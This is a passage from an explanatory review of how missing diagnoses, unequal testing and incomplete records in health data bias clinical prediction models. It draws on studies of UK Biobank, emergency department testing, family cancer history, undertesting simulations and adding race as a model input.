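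| Condition | Result in the disease range | People in the range | Without a record | Of these, recorded within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | HbA1c of 48 mmol/mol or more | 6,663 | 1,245 (19%) | 81% |
| Chronic kidney disease | Low kidney function on two separate blood markers | 1,967 | 628 (32%) | 55% |
| Anaemia | Haemoglobin below 12 g/dL in women or 13 g/dL in men | 7,600 | 4,694 (62%) | 31% |

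In England and Wales, 81% of participants with diabetes-range values had a diagnosis or prescription within a year of their first abnormal result, compared with 37% for kidney disease and 38% for anaemia. A lack of later tests does not explain the slow recording of kidney disease and anaemia, because general practices retested at least 85% of the participants whose condition was unrecorded, for each condition. Many records therefore contained the abnormal result without the diagnosis that developers would use as a label.

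Some diagnoses were probably missing because doctors reasonably chose not to record anaemia when results were borderline. Within five years, 23% of people whose haemoglobin was less than 0.5 g/dL below the threshold had anaemia recorded, compared with 54% of those at least 2 g/dL below it. Nearly half of the most severe cases therefore still had no recorded diagnosis.

A single blood test can also pick up a temporary abnormality. UK Biobank remeasured some participants in 2012 and 2013. Among those who still had no recorded diagnosis, only 26% of the anaemia group were still in the disease range, compared with 43% of the diabetes group and 70% of the kidney group. The diabetes figure is based on only 23 people. These percentages probably understate how often abnormal values last, because people with lasting disease had more chances to be diagnosed and leave the unrecorded group. Still, the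 62% for anaemia is better read as the share of low results without a recorded diagnosis than as the share of anaemia that doctors missed. With stricter thresholds, the unrecorded share was 50% for anaemia and 13% for diabetes.

UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and less deprived than the general population, so its figures may be too low for the country as a whole. The Office for National Statistics' *Risk factors for pre-diabetes and undiagnosed type 2 diabetes in England* (2024) used blood tests from 26,751 adults in randomly sampled households. It estimated that 30% of people with type 2 diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 19% who had no diabetes record in UK Biobank. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the household survey relied on people's own answers about past diagnoses and included adults as young as 16. In the survey, half of 16-to-44-year-olds with type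 2 diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 27% of those aged 75 and over.

### How missing diagnoses affect a model

Jeong and colleagues also had blood results from enrolment, which gave them a label that did not depend on diagnosis. Most developers lack such a label. The researchers trained two models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test, one on recorded diagnoses and the other on the blood results. Both used the same inputs, which came from records before enrolment and so excluded the blood results. The researchers then took participants who had no recorded diagnosis and had not been used in training, and checked the 10% with the highest scores.

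| Condition | Cases per 1,000 tests, random testing | Trained on recorded diagnoses | Trained on blood results | Fewer cases found with recorded diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 7.5 | 15.2 | 20.5 | 26% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 3.7 | 13.2 | 17.1 | 23% |
| Anaemia | 30 | 64.7 | 91.6 | 29% |

Models trained on recorded diagnoses still did at least twice as well as random testing. But with such a model, the clinic would have needed 15 tests to find each case of anaemia instead of 11. For more severe anaemia, with haemoglobin below 11 g/dL, the model trained on recorded diagnoses found 48% fewer cases.

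The models differed in whose data they were trained on as well as in their labels. The model trained on recorded diagnoses used data from everyone, including people already under treatment, whose records contain the visits and prescriptions that follow a diagnosis. The model trained on blood results used data only from people without a diagnosis. To separate the two effects, Jeong and colleagues trained a third model on everyone, counting a person as ill if either the record or the blood test indicated illness. The model trained on recorded diagnoses found 8% to 20% fewer cases than this third model, which is a better estimate of the effect of the label alone.

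The table's results come from gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. A simpler method, logistic regression, gave similar gaps for diabetes and anaemia but none for kidney disease. The kidney disease model trained on blood results fitted poorly, probably because it had only about 500 cases to learn from. When the researchers removed the 512 inputs that counted past medical codes, a 17% gap appeared.

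For diabetes, the whole difference was among non-white participants. The model trained on recorded diagnoses selected 26% of them for testing and found 32% of their unrecorded cases. The model trained on blood results selected 74% and found 89%. Among white participants, both models found about the same share. Finding the extra cases required testing many more people, and only about 3% of the non-white participants selected had a result in the diabetes range. Some of that 3% may not have had diabetes, because earlier research found that HbA1c can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

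A developer without such blood tests might check a model against later diagnoses. In this study, that would have favoured the wrong model for anaemia. Of the four kinds of model, the one trained on diagnoses made over the next five years was the best at predicting later diagnoses but the worst at finding low haemoglobin at enrolment. The cost-based score had also looked accurate when checked against its own label. Later diagnoses were a better check for diabetes, which doctors record quickly, but even those diagnoses were often late. Of the people whose diabetes was first recorded in the year after enrolment, 48% had already been in the diabetes range when they enrolled.

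Few health systems could afford to test everyone to train a model. Jeong and colleagues found that training on blood results from a random 10% of participants worked at least as well as a statistical correction for missing diagnoses, though the correction also relied on that sample.

### Who gets tested in the emergency department

Some diagnoses are missing because nobody ordered the test. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared how often Black and white adults received seven laboratory tests in the emergency departments of Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The Boston records are part of one of the datasets researchers most often use to train medical AI. Comparing testing rates doesn't require measuring disease, but the patients must be similar in every respect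 that should determine whether they are tested.

In the unadjusted Boston data, 69.6% of white patients' visits included a complete blood count, against 60.5% of Black patients' visits. But the white patients' median age was nine years higher, and on average they had more urgent triage scores. The researchers therefore paired each Black patient's visit with a white patient's visit at the same hospital, matching exactly on age, sex, main complaint and triage score, and dropped visits that had no match. This left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor. The table shows the four tests with a clear difference at both hospitals.

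| Test | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Difference, Boston (points) | Difference, Ann Arbor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Metabolic panel (blood chemistry) | 63.2% | 61.7% | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| Blood culture (bloodstream infection) | 10.3% | 9.5% | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Troponin (heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 | −2.2 |

Most of the original gap in blood count testing disappeared after matching, and Black patients received more troponin tests than white patients. The University of Michigan's press release, *Accounting for bias in medical data* (Smith, 2024), however, describes gaps of up to 4.5%, larger than any in the main matched comparison, and does not mention troponin.

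Matching can hide inequality as well as remove irrelevant differences. If nurses give Black patients less urgent triage scores than they should, a Black patient may be sicker than a white patient with the same score. Chang and colleagues repeated the match without triage scores and got similar results. They could not match on everything a doctor would consider, such as past illnesses or how sick the patient looked. They also had to drop about half of Black patients' visits in Boston and almost a third in Ann Arbor. Because they did not know how much testing was appropriate, they could not tell whether a higher rate for white patients meant that doctors tested too few Black patients, too many white patients, or both.

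Gaps of this size would not hide much disease by themselves. If one in ten blood cultures finds an infection, the difference in testing in Boston would remove roughly one infection per 1,000 visits from Black patients' records. The study of missed strokes in Florida found a far larger gap, but it examined people who had the disease, while Chang and colleagues examined all patients who visited. A small average difference across all visits could include a large one among the few patients for whom the test matters most.

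### Missing family history

Gaps in a model's inputs can exclude people even when the label is accurate. Some US health systems use software that searches records for a family history of cancer to identify patients who should be offered genetic services. In *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022) examined the records that such software would search, covering 522,105 primary care patients aged 25 to 60 at the University of Utah's health system and at NYU Langone Health in New York.

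| Patients | Any cancer family history recorded, Utah | Any cancer family history recorded, New York |
|---|---|---|
| White | 42.8% | 33.8% |
| Black | 17.3% | 24.4% |
| English-speaking | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| Spanish-speaking | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Women | 43.0% | 34.9% |
| Men | 30.8% | 23.1% |

Existing entries were often too vague to use. In Utah, 17.4% of entries for white patients specified which type of relative had cancer, compared with 9.5% for Black patients. Hardly any entries in either system gave the relative's age at diagnosis, which matters for judging inherited risk. The software selected 7,340 patients in Utah and 21,913 in New York. White, English-speaking and female patients made up a larger share of those selected than of all patients.

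Unlike the UK Biobank study, this one had no independent source against which to check the records. A patient with no recorded family history of cancer may come from a family without cancer. But that does not easily explain why Utah's records contained family history of any kind for 70.8% of white patients and 54.3% of Black patients. The researchers searched only the structured fields of the record, not doctors' notes, and could not determine why information was missing. Patients may not know their relatives' diagnoses, or a conversation through an interpreter may leave less time for the subject. Some of these possible causes have little to do with access to care.

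### Why the gaps run in different directions

In UK Biobank, anaemia was less often missing from the records of disadvantaged groups, which suggests that barriers to care are not the only influence on records. Among people with low haemoglobin and no record of anaemia, doctors recorded it within five years for 36% of the most deprived fifth, compared with 25% of the least deprived, and for 44% of non-white participants, compared with 30% of white participants. The same groups had also been more likely to have a record at enrolment. Differences in severity did not explain this. Some inherited blood disorders that are more common in non-white participants count as anaemia in the records, but leaving out their codes only reduced the ethnic gap from 14 percentage points to 11.

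The ethnic difference was in the opposite direction for diabetes, which doctors recorded more slowly in non-white participants after adjustment for other characteristics. That difference was no longer clear once the researchers also adjusted for severity. Doctors recorded diabetes faster in more deprived participants. For kidney disease, neither deprivation nor ethnicity made a clear difference.

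People who see a doctor often for other reasons are probably more likely to have a new disease diagnosed. Someone with several illnesses has more blood tests, and one of them may reveal another disease. The Office for National Statistics found that people with type 2 diabetes were more likely to be undiagnosed if they were in better general health. *Hypertension and Diabetes in Non-Pregnant Women of Reproductive Age*, a US study, found that overweight and obese women with high blood pressure were more likely than other women with the condition to know they had it. Publicly insured women were half as likely to be unaware of it as privately insured women. Contact with care might also help explain why deprived participants in UK Biobank had more of their anaemia recorded, although the difference remained after adjusting for whether they had a haemoglobin test in the previous year.

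Doctors' expectations could also affect which patients they check for a condition. A doctor who associates anaemia with certain ethnic groups may be more likely to look for it in those patients, and a doctor who expects heart disease in Black patients may order more troponin tests for them. This is a guess, because neither Jeong and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues could observe doctors' reasons.

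Race and deprivation are also imperfect stand-ins for access. Studies that measure barriers more directly tend to find the expected pattern. In the United States, *Health Insurance Is Associated with Decreased Odds for Undiagnosed Prediabetes* found that privately insured adults had lower odds of undiagnosed diabetes than uninsured adults. The estimate for adults on Medicaid was similar in size but too imprecise to rule out no difference from uninsured adults.

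In China, *A potential pathway for identifying hypertension among urban residents aged 60+ years* compared two public insurance schemes, one for urban employees and a generally less generous one for other urban residents. Doctors had diagnosed high blood pressure in 52.1% of people in the employee scheme and 38.4% in the residents' scheme. Another 9.6% of people in the employee scheme and 18.5% in the residents' scheme had high blood pressure without a diagnosis. The totals were therefore 61.7% and 56.9%, so nearly two thirds of the apparent difference between the schemes came from missed diagnoses. Among people with high blood pressure, about 16% in the employee scheme and 32% in the residents' scheme were undiagnosed.

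When the same share of cases goes undiagnosed in every group, groups where the disease is more common have a higher proportion of undiagnosed people. In England, a similar share of type 2 diabetes cases was undiagnosed across ethnic groups, but the disease was more common among Black and Asian adults. As a result, 5% of all Black and Asian adults had undiagnosed diabetes, compared with 2% of adults in the White, Mixed and Other groups. A model trained on diagnoses could rank these groups by risk correctly and still underestimate the risk by more percentage points for Black and Asian adults.

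Care can be unequal even when records are complete. *Understanding high blood pressure* reports that Black Americans with high blood pressure are often aware of it, but that only about 22% have it under control. In the US study of women of reproductive age, uncontrolled high blood pressure was 1.7 times as common among Black women as among white women.

The people with the least access may be missing from these studies. Jeong and colleagues included only people registered with a general practice for at least a year, and Zink and colleagues included only people with linked health records. Chang and colleagues studied patients who had reached an emergency department, and Chavez-Yenter and colleagues studied patients who had seen a primary care doctor in the past three years. England's household survey did not require a medical record, but it covered only private households, so it left out homeless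 people. Most of these studies could not count people who have never seen a doctor, whose missing share is 100%.

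## Experiments that change the training data or the inputs

Patients with poor access to care also differ from other patients in age, illness and other ways, so a model may perform worse for them for reasons unrelated to missing records. Researchers can isolate a cause by changing one thing about the training data or the inputs and comparing the resulting predictions. The UK Biobank comparison between models trained on recorded diagnoses and models trained on blood results was one such experiment. Other experiments have removed diagnoses, filled in patients' histories or added each patient's race as an input.

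### Two definitions of unequal testing

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) studies how labelling untested patients as healthy affects a model when doctors test some groups less than others. It defines disparate censorship and undertesting separately because a lower testing rate isn't always a fault.

Disparate censorship means that two groups have different overall testing rates. (Statisticians call an outcome censored when nobody can observe it.) If *t* = 1 means that a doctor tested the patient, disparate censorship occurs whenever

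P(*t* = 1 | group 0) ≠ P(*t* = 1 | group 1)

Undertesting compares patients who have the same risk of disease, *r*. Doctors undertest group 1 relative to group 0 if

∫ max(0, P(*t* = 1 | *r*, group 0) − P(*t* = 1 | *r*, group 1)) d*r* > 0

The integral adds up group 1's shortfall in testing at every level of risk. The shortfall counts as zero where doctors test group 1 more, so extra tests for low-risk patients can't offset missing tests for high-risk ones.

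Doctors can test two groups at the same rate and still undertest one of them. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in a better-served group are at high risk, and doctors test 16 of them and 8 of the other 80. In a worse-served group of 100, 40 people are at high risk, and doctors test 18 of them and 6 of the other 60. Doctors test 24 people in each group, but they test 80% of the high-risk people in the first and only 45% in the second.

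In the Boston emergency department records, by contrast, most of the gap in blood count testing disappeared when researchers compared similar patients, which suggests that these records have disparate censorship but much less undertesting.

### Why identical groups show no gap

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens then worked out when undertesting makes a model perform better for one group than for another. They used AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. They calculated it within each group and across groups, taking the sick patient from one group and the healthy patient from the other. If the two cross-group AUCs differ, sick patients in one group are more likely to rank below healthy patients in the other group than the other way round.

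In the first of three settings, two groups differ only in how often doctors test them. Both groups have the same mix of ages, symptoms and other inputs, and the same inputs imply the same risk in both. The model can't tell the groups apart, so it gives both the same range of scores. Undertesting one group then produces no gap in performance.

The predictions can still be wrong. In the earlier example, 200 people in each group of 1,000 were sick, but the records contained 160 cases from one group and 100 from the other. A model that can't tell the groups apart will learn an average risk of 260 in 2,000, or 13%, and apply it to both, although the actual rate in both is 20%. The missed diagnoses in the worse-served group lower the predictions for everyone, and an auditor looking for a gap between the groups would find none.

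Chang, Sjoding and Wiens think this setting is unlikely in practice. Even if developers leave out race, other inputs usually differ between racial groups.

In the second setting, the groups have different inputs, but people with the same inputs still have the same risk. For example, high blood pressure might be more common in one group. Undertesting the higher-risk group can then create a gap between the groups, but undertesting the lower-risk group doesn't necessarily do so. Most sick people are in the higher-risk group, so undertesting it removes many more cases from the training data.

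In the third setting, the same inputs imply different risks for different groups, as when heart attacks cause different symptoms in women and men. The effect on the model depends on which patients doctors miss. If doctors always test the sickest members of a group first, a stricter standard for testing that group hides cases but leaves the order of risk intact, and a model that knows each patient's group can still learn that order. If doctors look for symptoms typical of the other group, they may miss some of the sickest patients, and the model will learn the wrong order.

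### Simulated undertesting

The researchers checked these results on simulated patients. A formula turned each patient's ten inputs into a score, and everyone who scored 5 or more had the disease. Simulated doctors tested everyone whose score reached a threshold and a small random share of the rest. With a threshold of 5, the doctors missed no sick patients, but when they used a threshold of 7 for one group, they missed most of its sick patients who scored between 5 and 7. The researchers trained each model on 2,000 patients, checked it against the true disease status of 20,000 others, and repeated this 100 times.

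The table shows the second setting, in which one group was at higher risk. The threshold was 7 for the undertested group and 5 for the other.

| Undertested group | AUC, lower-risk group | AUC, higher-risk group | Gap | Gap between cross-group figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.007 | 0.039 |
| Higher-risk | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.166 |
| Lower-risk | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.010 | 0.057 |

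The small gaps in the first row come from the limited training data. Undertesting the higher-risk group widened them a great deal, but undertesting the lower-risk group hardly changed them.

Undertesting the higher-risk group also reduced AUC more in the lower-risk group (by 0.133) than in the higher-risk group (by 0.090), even though the lower-risk group's labels were all correct. Both groups shared one model, so wrong labels in one group affected predictions for the other. Comparing AUC within each group would have suggested that the fully tested group had the data problem.

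In the third setting, the model's inputs included each patient's group, and its performance fell only in the undertested group. At a threshold of 7, its AUC was 0.834 in that group and 0.977 in the fully tested group, even when the disease followed the same formula in both. In theory, enough training data would eliminate this gap, but 2,000 patients were evidently too few.

A gap also appeared when both groups had a threshold of 5 but different signs of disease. The researchers changed how two of the ten inputs related to disease in one group, while doctors kept testing everyone by the other group's signs. AUC in the group with the changed signs fell to 0.939. Applying the same rule to everyone can therefore still lead to undertesting if the rule suits only some patients.

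The simulation is much simpler than medical practice. In it, the inputs determine exactly who has the disease, a test settles the diagnosis, and doctors apply precise thresholds. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens expected their assumptions to hold partially in practice but could not say to what extent.

### A proposed feedback loop

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens also described how a model could make undertesting worse. If doctors test a group too little and developers label its untested members healthy, the model learns to underestimate the group's risk. Doctors who see the low scores may then order even fewer tests, and the next model learns from their decisions.

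This loop is a hypothesis. The researchers trained each simulated model once and never let its predictions influence later testing. To observe the whole loop in a hospital, someone would have to track testing decisions before and after a model is introduced, then examine a later model trained on the new records.

The birth calculator provides evidence for only one step. Some doctors scheduled surgery because of a low score, so the prediction changed which outcomes the records could show. But the calculator was trained only on data from before its release, which include none of those decisions.

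A model could also increase testing in an undertested group if it gave some overlooked patients higher scores than their doctors would have, and the doctors acted on those scores. Whether a feedback loop forms depends on how the model compares with doctors' existing judgement and how much doctors rely on the model.

### Removing and restoring medical history

*Potential source of bias in AI models* cites a 2017 review of 107 prediction tools based on health records, 49 of which did not account for missing data. Developers who do account for it commonly assume that any test nobody ordered would have had a normal result, and fill in a normal value. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) note in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* that researchers don't understand well how unequal patterns of missing data affect fairness between groups.

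Researchers can study this distortion by deleting entries from real records. Emily Getzen and Qi Long did so for their 2023 study *Mining for Equitable Health*, which they described in an interview with Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. They removed different amounts of data to mimic different levels of access to care, then trained models on what remained. The models performed poorly for patients with less access, and performance suffered more for Black patients than for white patients. Models that predicted diagnoses of hypertension and diabetes showed strong disparities.

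Getzen and Long removed related entries together. A record that omits a patient's diabetes diagnosis usually omits her insulin as well, because both come from the same care. If researchers delete entries independently, the insulin often remains and still indicates diabetes, so the experiment understates the harm from missing data. Getzen and Long concluded that existing methods had understated it in this way.

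Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, studied the effect of adding information to the inputs of a model patterned on TriageGO, software that helps emergency departments decide whom to see first. These inputs include the problem list, the part of a record where clinicians keep track of a patient's conditions. The researchers trained the model on problem lists as they stood on arrival for 61,782 visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital by Black and white patients. They then tested it once with those lists and once with the fuller lists that existed when the visit ended.

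The fuller lists improved predictions of hospital admission about equally for Black and white patients. AUC rose from 0.773 to 0.830 for Black patients and from 0.741 to 0.799 for white patients. At the study's cut-off, the share of admitted patients the model missed fell from 42% to 27% among Black patients and from 39% to 23% among white patients, but false alarms rose in both groups. One measure of calibration improved more for white patients.

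Teeple and colleagues concluded that gaps in the problem list were unlikely to be causing large racial disparities in this model. However, the fuller lists from the end of the visit were probably still less complete for Black patients. At arrival, the list was empty for about 36% of visits in both groups. By the end of the visit, it was empty for 24% of Black patients' visits and 20% of white patients' visits. Black patients more often left without seeing a clinician and more often went home from the emergency department, so staff had fewer chances to add to these patients' lists.

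Some of the improvement may also be artificial. Staff have more time to add entries for patients who stay in hospital than for those who go home, so a long list at the end of a visit can indicate that the patient was admitted, which is the outcome the model was supposed to predict. The researchers repeated the analysis without updating the entries for sepsis and acute kidney injury, two conditions that can develop in hospital, and got similar results. That check does not cover older conditions that staff first recorded during a long stay.

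### What simulated gaps cannot prove

Getzen and Long said they used simulation because researchers who delete data themselves know exactly what is missing, which is rarely true of real records. But they had to decide which entries to remove and from whom, and a different choice could have produced a different result. In the simulation of undertesting, for example, the size of the gap depended mainly on which group the researchers had made higher-risk.

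Such an experiment can show that a certain pattern of missing data would harm a group if it existed. Checking real patients' records against blood tests and surveys can show whether the pattern exists, and some results have been surprising. In UK Biobank, anaemia was missing less often from the records of deprived participants, so a simulation that assumed worse records for poorer patients would have reversed the actual pattern for anaemia.

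The records that researchers start with also have gaps. If a hospital never diagnosed a patient's diabetes, her record lacks it before the experiment begins, and the label used to judge the model lacks it too. The experiment then measures the effect of losing more data from records that were already incomplete. That effect could be larger or smaller than the effect of the original gaps.

### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

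In the audit of the cost-based score, a better label raised the share of Black patients selected for extra care. A 2021 study of knee pain, which Chang, Sjoding and Wiens cite alongside that audit, used a different label for X-rays. Doctors usually grade knee arthritis on a five-point scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, and earlier researchers tended to look for explanations outside the knee, such as stress.

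The study used X-rays from 4,172 US patients who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained a neural network directly on the images to predict the pain patients reported in each knee. They tested it on 1,295 patients whose images they had not used for training.

Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients on a 100-point pain scale. Among knees with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Among knees for which the network predicted the same pain, the gap was 6.1 points, so its predictions accounted for 43%. The predictions also accounted for more of the pain gaps by income (32%, against 16% for the grade) and education (30% against 8%). Much of the extra pain therefore seems to come from damage that is visible on an X-ray but missed by the standard grade.

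To check whether the network was recognising patients' race from the images and using it to predict their pain, the researchers compared it with the grade within each racial group, and it still predicted pain better. It also kept its advantage when they sorted its predictions into five levels to test whether it did better only because it used a finer scale. The main comparison was with radiologists' own grades, though, and a second network trained to predict those grades would have shown more directly how much of the improvement came from changing the label.

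The composition of the training data also mattered. The researchers retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on equally large but diverse sets. The network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial pain gap as the standard grade did, while the networks trained on diverse sets accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. All of them were trained to predict reported pain, so using this better label did not fully make up for the missing patients.

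These results could affect who gets surgery, since patients with worse grades are more likely to receive a knee replacement. If surgeons required severe pain and a severe grade, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify, compared with 22% if the network's measure replaced the grade. The study only calculated eligibility and did not follow anyone through surgery. The researchers also could not identify which features of the knee the network was using. Its predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the standard grade.

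Reported pain is an imperfect label because stress or depression may influence it and people use pain scales differently. But it has a major advantage here over a diagnosis or a bill, because patients can report pain that no doctor has taken seriously.

### Adding race to a cancer model

Adding race as an input can help a model whose other inputs are less reliable for some groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested this with family history of colorectal cancer. This history is often missing from Black patients' records, for example in health systems in Utah and New York. If doctors never asked a patient about her relatives, the lack of a recorded family history is weak evidence about her risk.

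The researchers used a study of 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black, recruited mainly at community health centres. Participants reported their relatives' cancers when they joined. The researchers then used follow-up surveys, cancer registries and death records to identify who developed colorectal cancer over the next ten years. Black participants developed it slightly more often (1.5% against 1.3%), but they were less likely to report a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know.

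Among White participants, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74%. Among Black participants it made no measurable difference, with an odds ratio of 0.98 and a margin of error from 0.72 to 1.29. A model without race applied one figure to everyone, a 26% increase, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. The researchers then added race and let the effect of family history differ by race. In the new model, the increase was 80% for White participants and 2% for Black participants. Black participants without a reported family history had 1.38 times the odds of White participants without one in this model.

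Adding race made the predictions better calibrated for both groups, because the model without it had underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. Black participants' share of the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. If a health system offered screening to that half, more Black patients would get it. The ranking hardly improved, with overall AUC rising from 0.606 to 0.613. Both models were poor at identifying which individuals would develop cancer.

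Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson consider underreported family history an important contributor to these results, but simple arithmetic suggests that other causes matter more. Suppose that one in ten Black participants without a reported family history had one, and that it raised their odds by 80%. The group's average odds would then rise by about 8%, far less than the 38% in the model. The researchers also say that the higher odds probably have several causes, including unequal screening, access to care and environmental factors.

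Missing reports also don't easily explain why family history predicted nothing among Black participants. If one in ten histories were missing and the true increase in odds were 74%, people who reported a family history would still have about 62% higher odds than those who did not. Mistaken reports may have contributed, since they would dilute the effect much more. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that race improved this model's calibration than that it did so by correcting for missing family histories.

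### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Developers often assume that more information can only help a model. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, proved that this can fail when the label is a proxy. Let *Y* be the outcome of interest, *Y*′ the proxy, *X* the inputs already in the model and *Z* the extra input. The simple model predicts E[*Y*′ | *X*] and the fuller model predicts E[*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*]. The simple model is at least as accurate for *Y*, measured by average squared error, whenever

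Cov(E[*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*], *Y* | *X*) ≤ 0

Adding an input does not help if, among people whose other inputs are the same, those for whom the larger model predicts more of the proxy do not tend to have more of the real outcome. In many models, this means developers should leave out an input that, among such people, is positively correlated with the proxy but negatively correlated with the real outcome, or the reverse.

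In the example with two groups of 1,000 people, the model without group membership predicts 13% for everyone, seven percentage points below the true rate of 20%. With group membership, it predicts 16% for the better-served group and 10% for the worse-served one, which are too low by four and ten points. The average squared error rises from 49 to 58. Adding group membership therefore makes the model fit the records better but predict the actual rates of disease less accurately, and all the extra error falls on the worse-served group.

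An input that reflects access to care can be misleading if access also affects the other inputs. Suppose two patients have the same number of recorded diagnoses, but one has much better access to care. The patient with worse access is likely to be sicker, because doctors have probably missed more of that patient's conditions. A model trained to predict costs or new diagnoses may still assign a higher score to the patient with better access, because better access leads to more use of care.

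Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had released, which matched the statistical patterns of the patients in their audit. They trained two models to predict medical costs, one with 150 inputs, including age, sex, race and past costs, and the other with only the 128 inputs that described current health. However many places the programme had, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, and it selected more Black patients. Because the researchers removed past costs and demographic details together, the result does not show what removing race alone would have done.

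This is compatible with the cancer experiment because the labels were different. Black participants had more recorded colorectal cancer than White participants who were similar on the other inputs. Unless doctors were missing many more cancers in White participants, Black participants also had more actual cancer. Being Black therefore predicted higher rates of both recorded and actual cancer, so adding race made predictions more accurate. In the cost data, being Black predicted lower costs but worse health, since Black patients were sicker than White patients who cost the same. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson acknowledge that adding race may not help when the label is biased. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that extra inputs help when the label's errors are random and unrelated to any of the inputs.

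Hospital admission is a harder case, because nobody knows in which direction the label is wrong. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) compares two models trained on 376,211 emergency visits in Boston, one with race as an input and one without. Adding race lowered the predicted chance of admission by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for White patients. AUC was practically the same, at 0.839 with race and 0.838 without.

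The label records whether doctors admitted a patient, which may differ from whether the patient needed admission. If Black and Hispanic patients needed admission less often than White patients with similar vital signs and complaints, the model that uses race is more accurate. If doctors sent too many of them home, the model reproduces that mistake. Licoppe and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right from admission records alone or from the nearly identical AUCs.

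The rule about signs is therefore hard to apply when developers need it most, because they can calculate an input's relationship with the label but usually have to assume its relationship with the real outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the real outcome in a small sample, even one too small to train a model on, and using it to decide which inputs to keep. If that is impossible, they suggest simulating the outcome under a range of plausible assumptions to see whether the decision changes.

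### Large models trained on health records

Most of the models in these experiments learned to predict a single label that developers chose. Some newer models first learn from whole health records. In this stage, called pre-training, they learn to predict hidden or future entries, such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, from the other entries in a patient's record. Developers then adapt them to particular tasks, such as predicting heart failure.

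A model that learns to predict the next entry in a patient's record has to learn doctors' habits as well as patients' illnesses. If doctors rarely order a certain test for a group, the best prediction for a member of that group is that the test will not appear. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, warns that pre-training on raw records risks building such patterns into the model and passing them on to every later use. Zheng's examples are tests missing because a clinician thought them unnecessary and diagnoses recorded only when billing requires them.

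The paper proposes flagging poor or biased records before training and having the model show clinicians the group of similar patients behind each prediction. Showing similar patients would help only if their records were reliable. If most of those patients also had undiagnosed diabetes, the comparison would make a low prediction look well supported.

Zheng's warning is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it is consistent with the results from smaller models. Large models could do better or worse. A large model might infer an unrecorded disease by combining many weak signals in the rest of the record. It might also use such signals to identify patients with poor access to care and learn to predict fewer diagnoses for them, as if developers had added group membership as an input. Standard evaluations may not show which of these happens. Zheng cites a review of 84 models of this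 kind, which found that most evaluations gave little insight into whether the models would be useful to health systems.

Later entries in the same records would be a poor way to check a large model, as later diagnoses were for anaemia in UK Biobank. A better test would use people whose blood researchers had analysed whether or not they needed it. If the model gave low risk scores for diabetes to people who had it but were undiagnosed, and did so more often in groups with poor access to care, it would have learned to reproduce the gaps in the records as well as to predict the disease.

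## Inferring undiagnosed disease from incomplete records

Most health systems can't test everyone, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate undiagnosed disease from existing records. These methods all try to work out what the records would show if everyone had been tested equally. To do this, they add assumptions to the data, and their estimates can be no better than those assumptions.

### Why records alone are not enough

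For any group of people,

recorded rate = actual rate of disease × share of cases recorded

A recorded disease rate of 10% could mean that 20% of a group have the disease and doctors have diagnosed half of them, or that 10% have it and doctors have diagnosed them all. In statistical terms, the actual rate is not identifiable from these records. Collecting a million more records in the same way would measure the 10% more precisely, but would not help anyone choose between the two explanations.

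*Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) gives intimate partner violence as an example. Clinicians are thought to diagnose only about a quarter of cases, and the share varies between racial groups. A low recorded rate in one group could therefore mean less violence or less recognition of it.

Records of who was tested help a little. Suppose that doctors tested 400 of the 1,000 people in the worse-served group from the earlier example, and 100 tested positive. The records would then show 100 sick people, 300 healthy people and 600 whose condition is unknown. Another 100 of those 600 are sick, which makes 200 in all, but the records don't show this. This is the selective labels problem, and the methods below differ mainly in what they assume about the 600 untested people.

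### Counting the untested as healthy

The simplest assumption is that none of the 600 is sick, which gives a rate of 10%. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) lists this as one of the three established assumptions for learning from data in which only some cases have labels. Developers often make this assumption without saying so.

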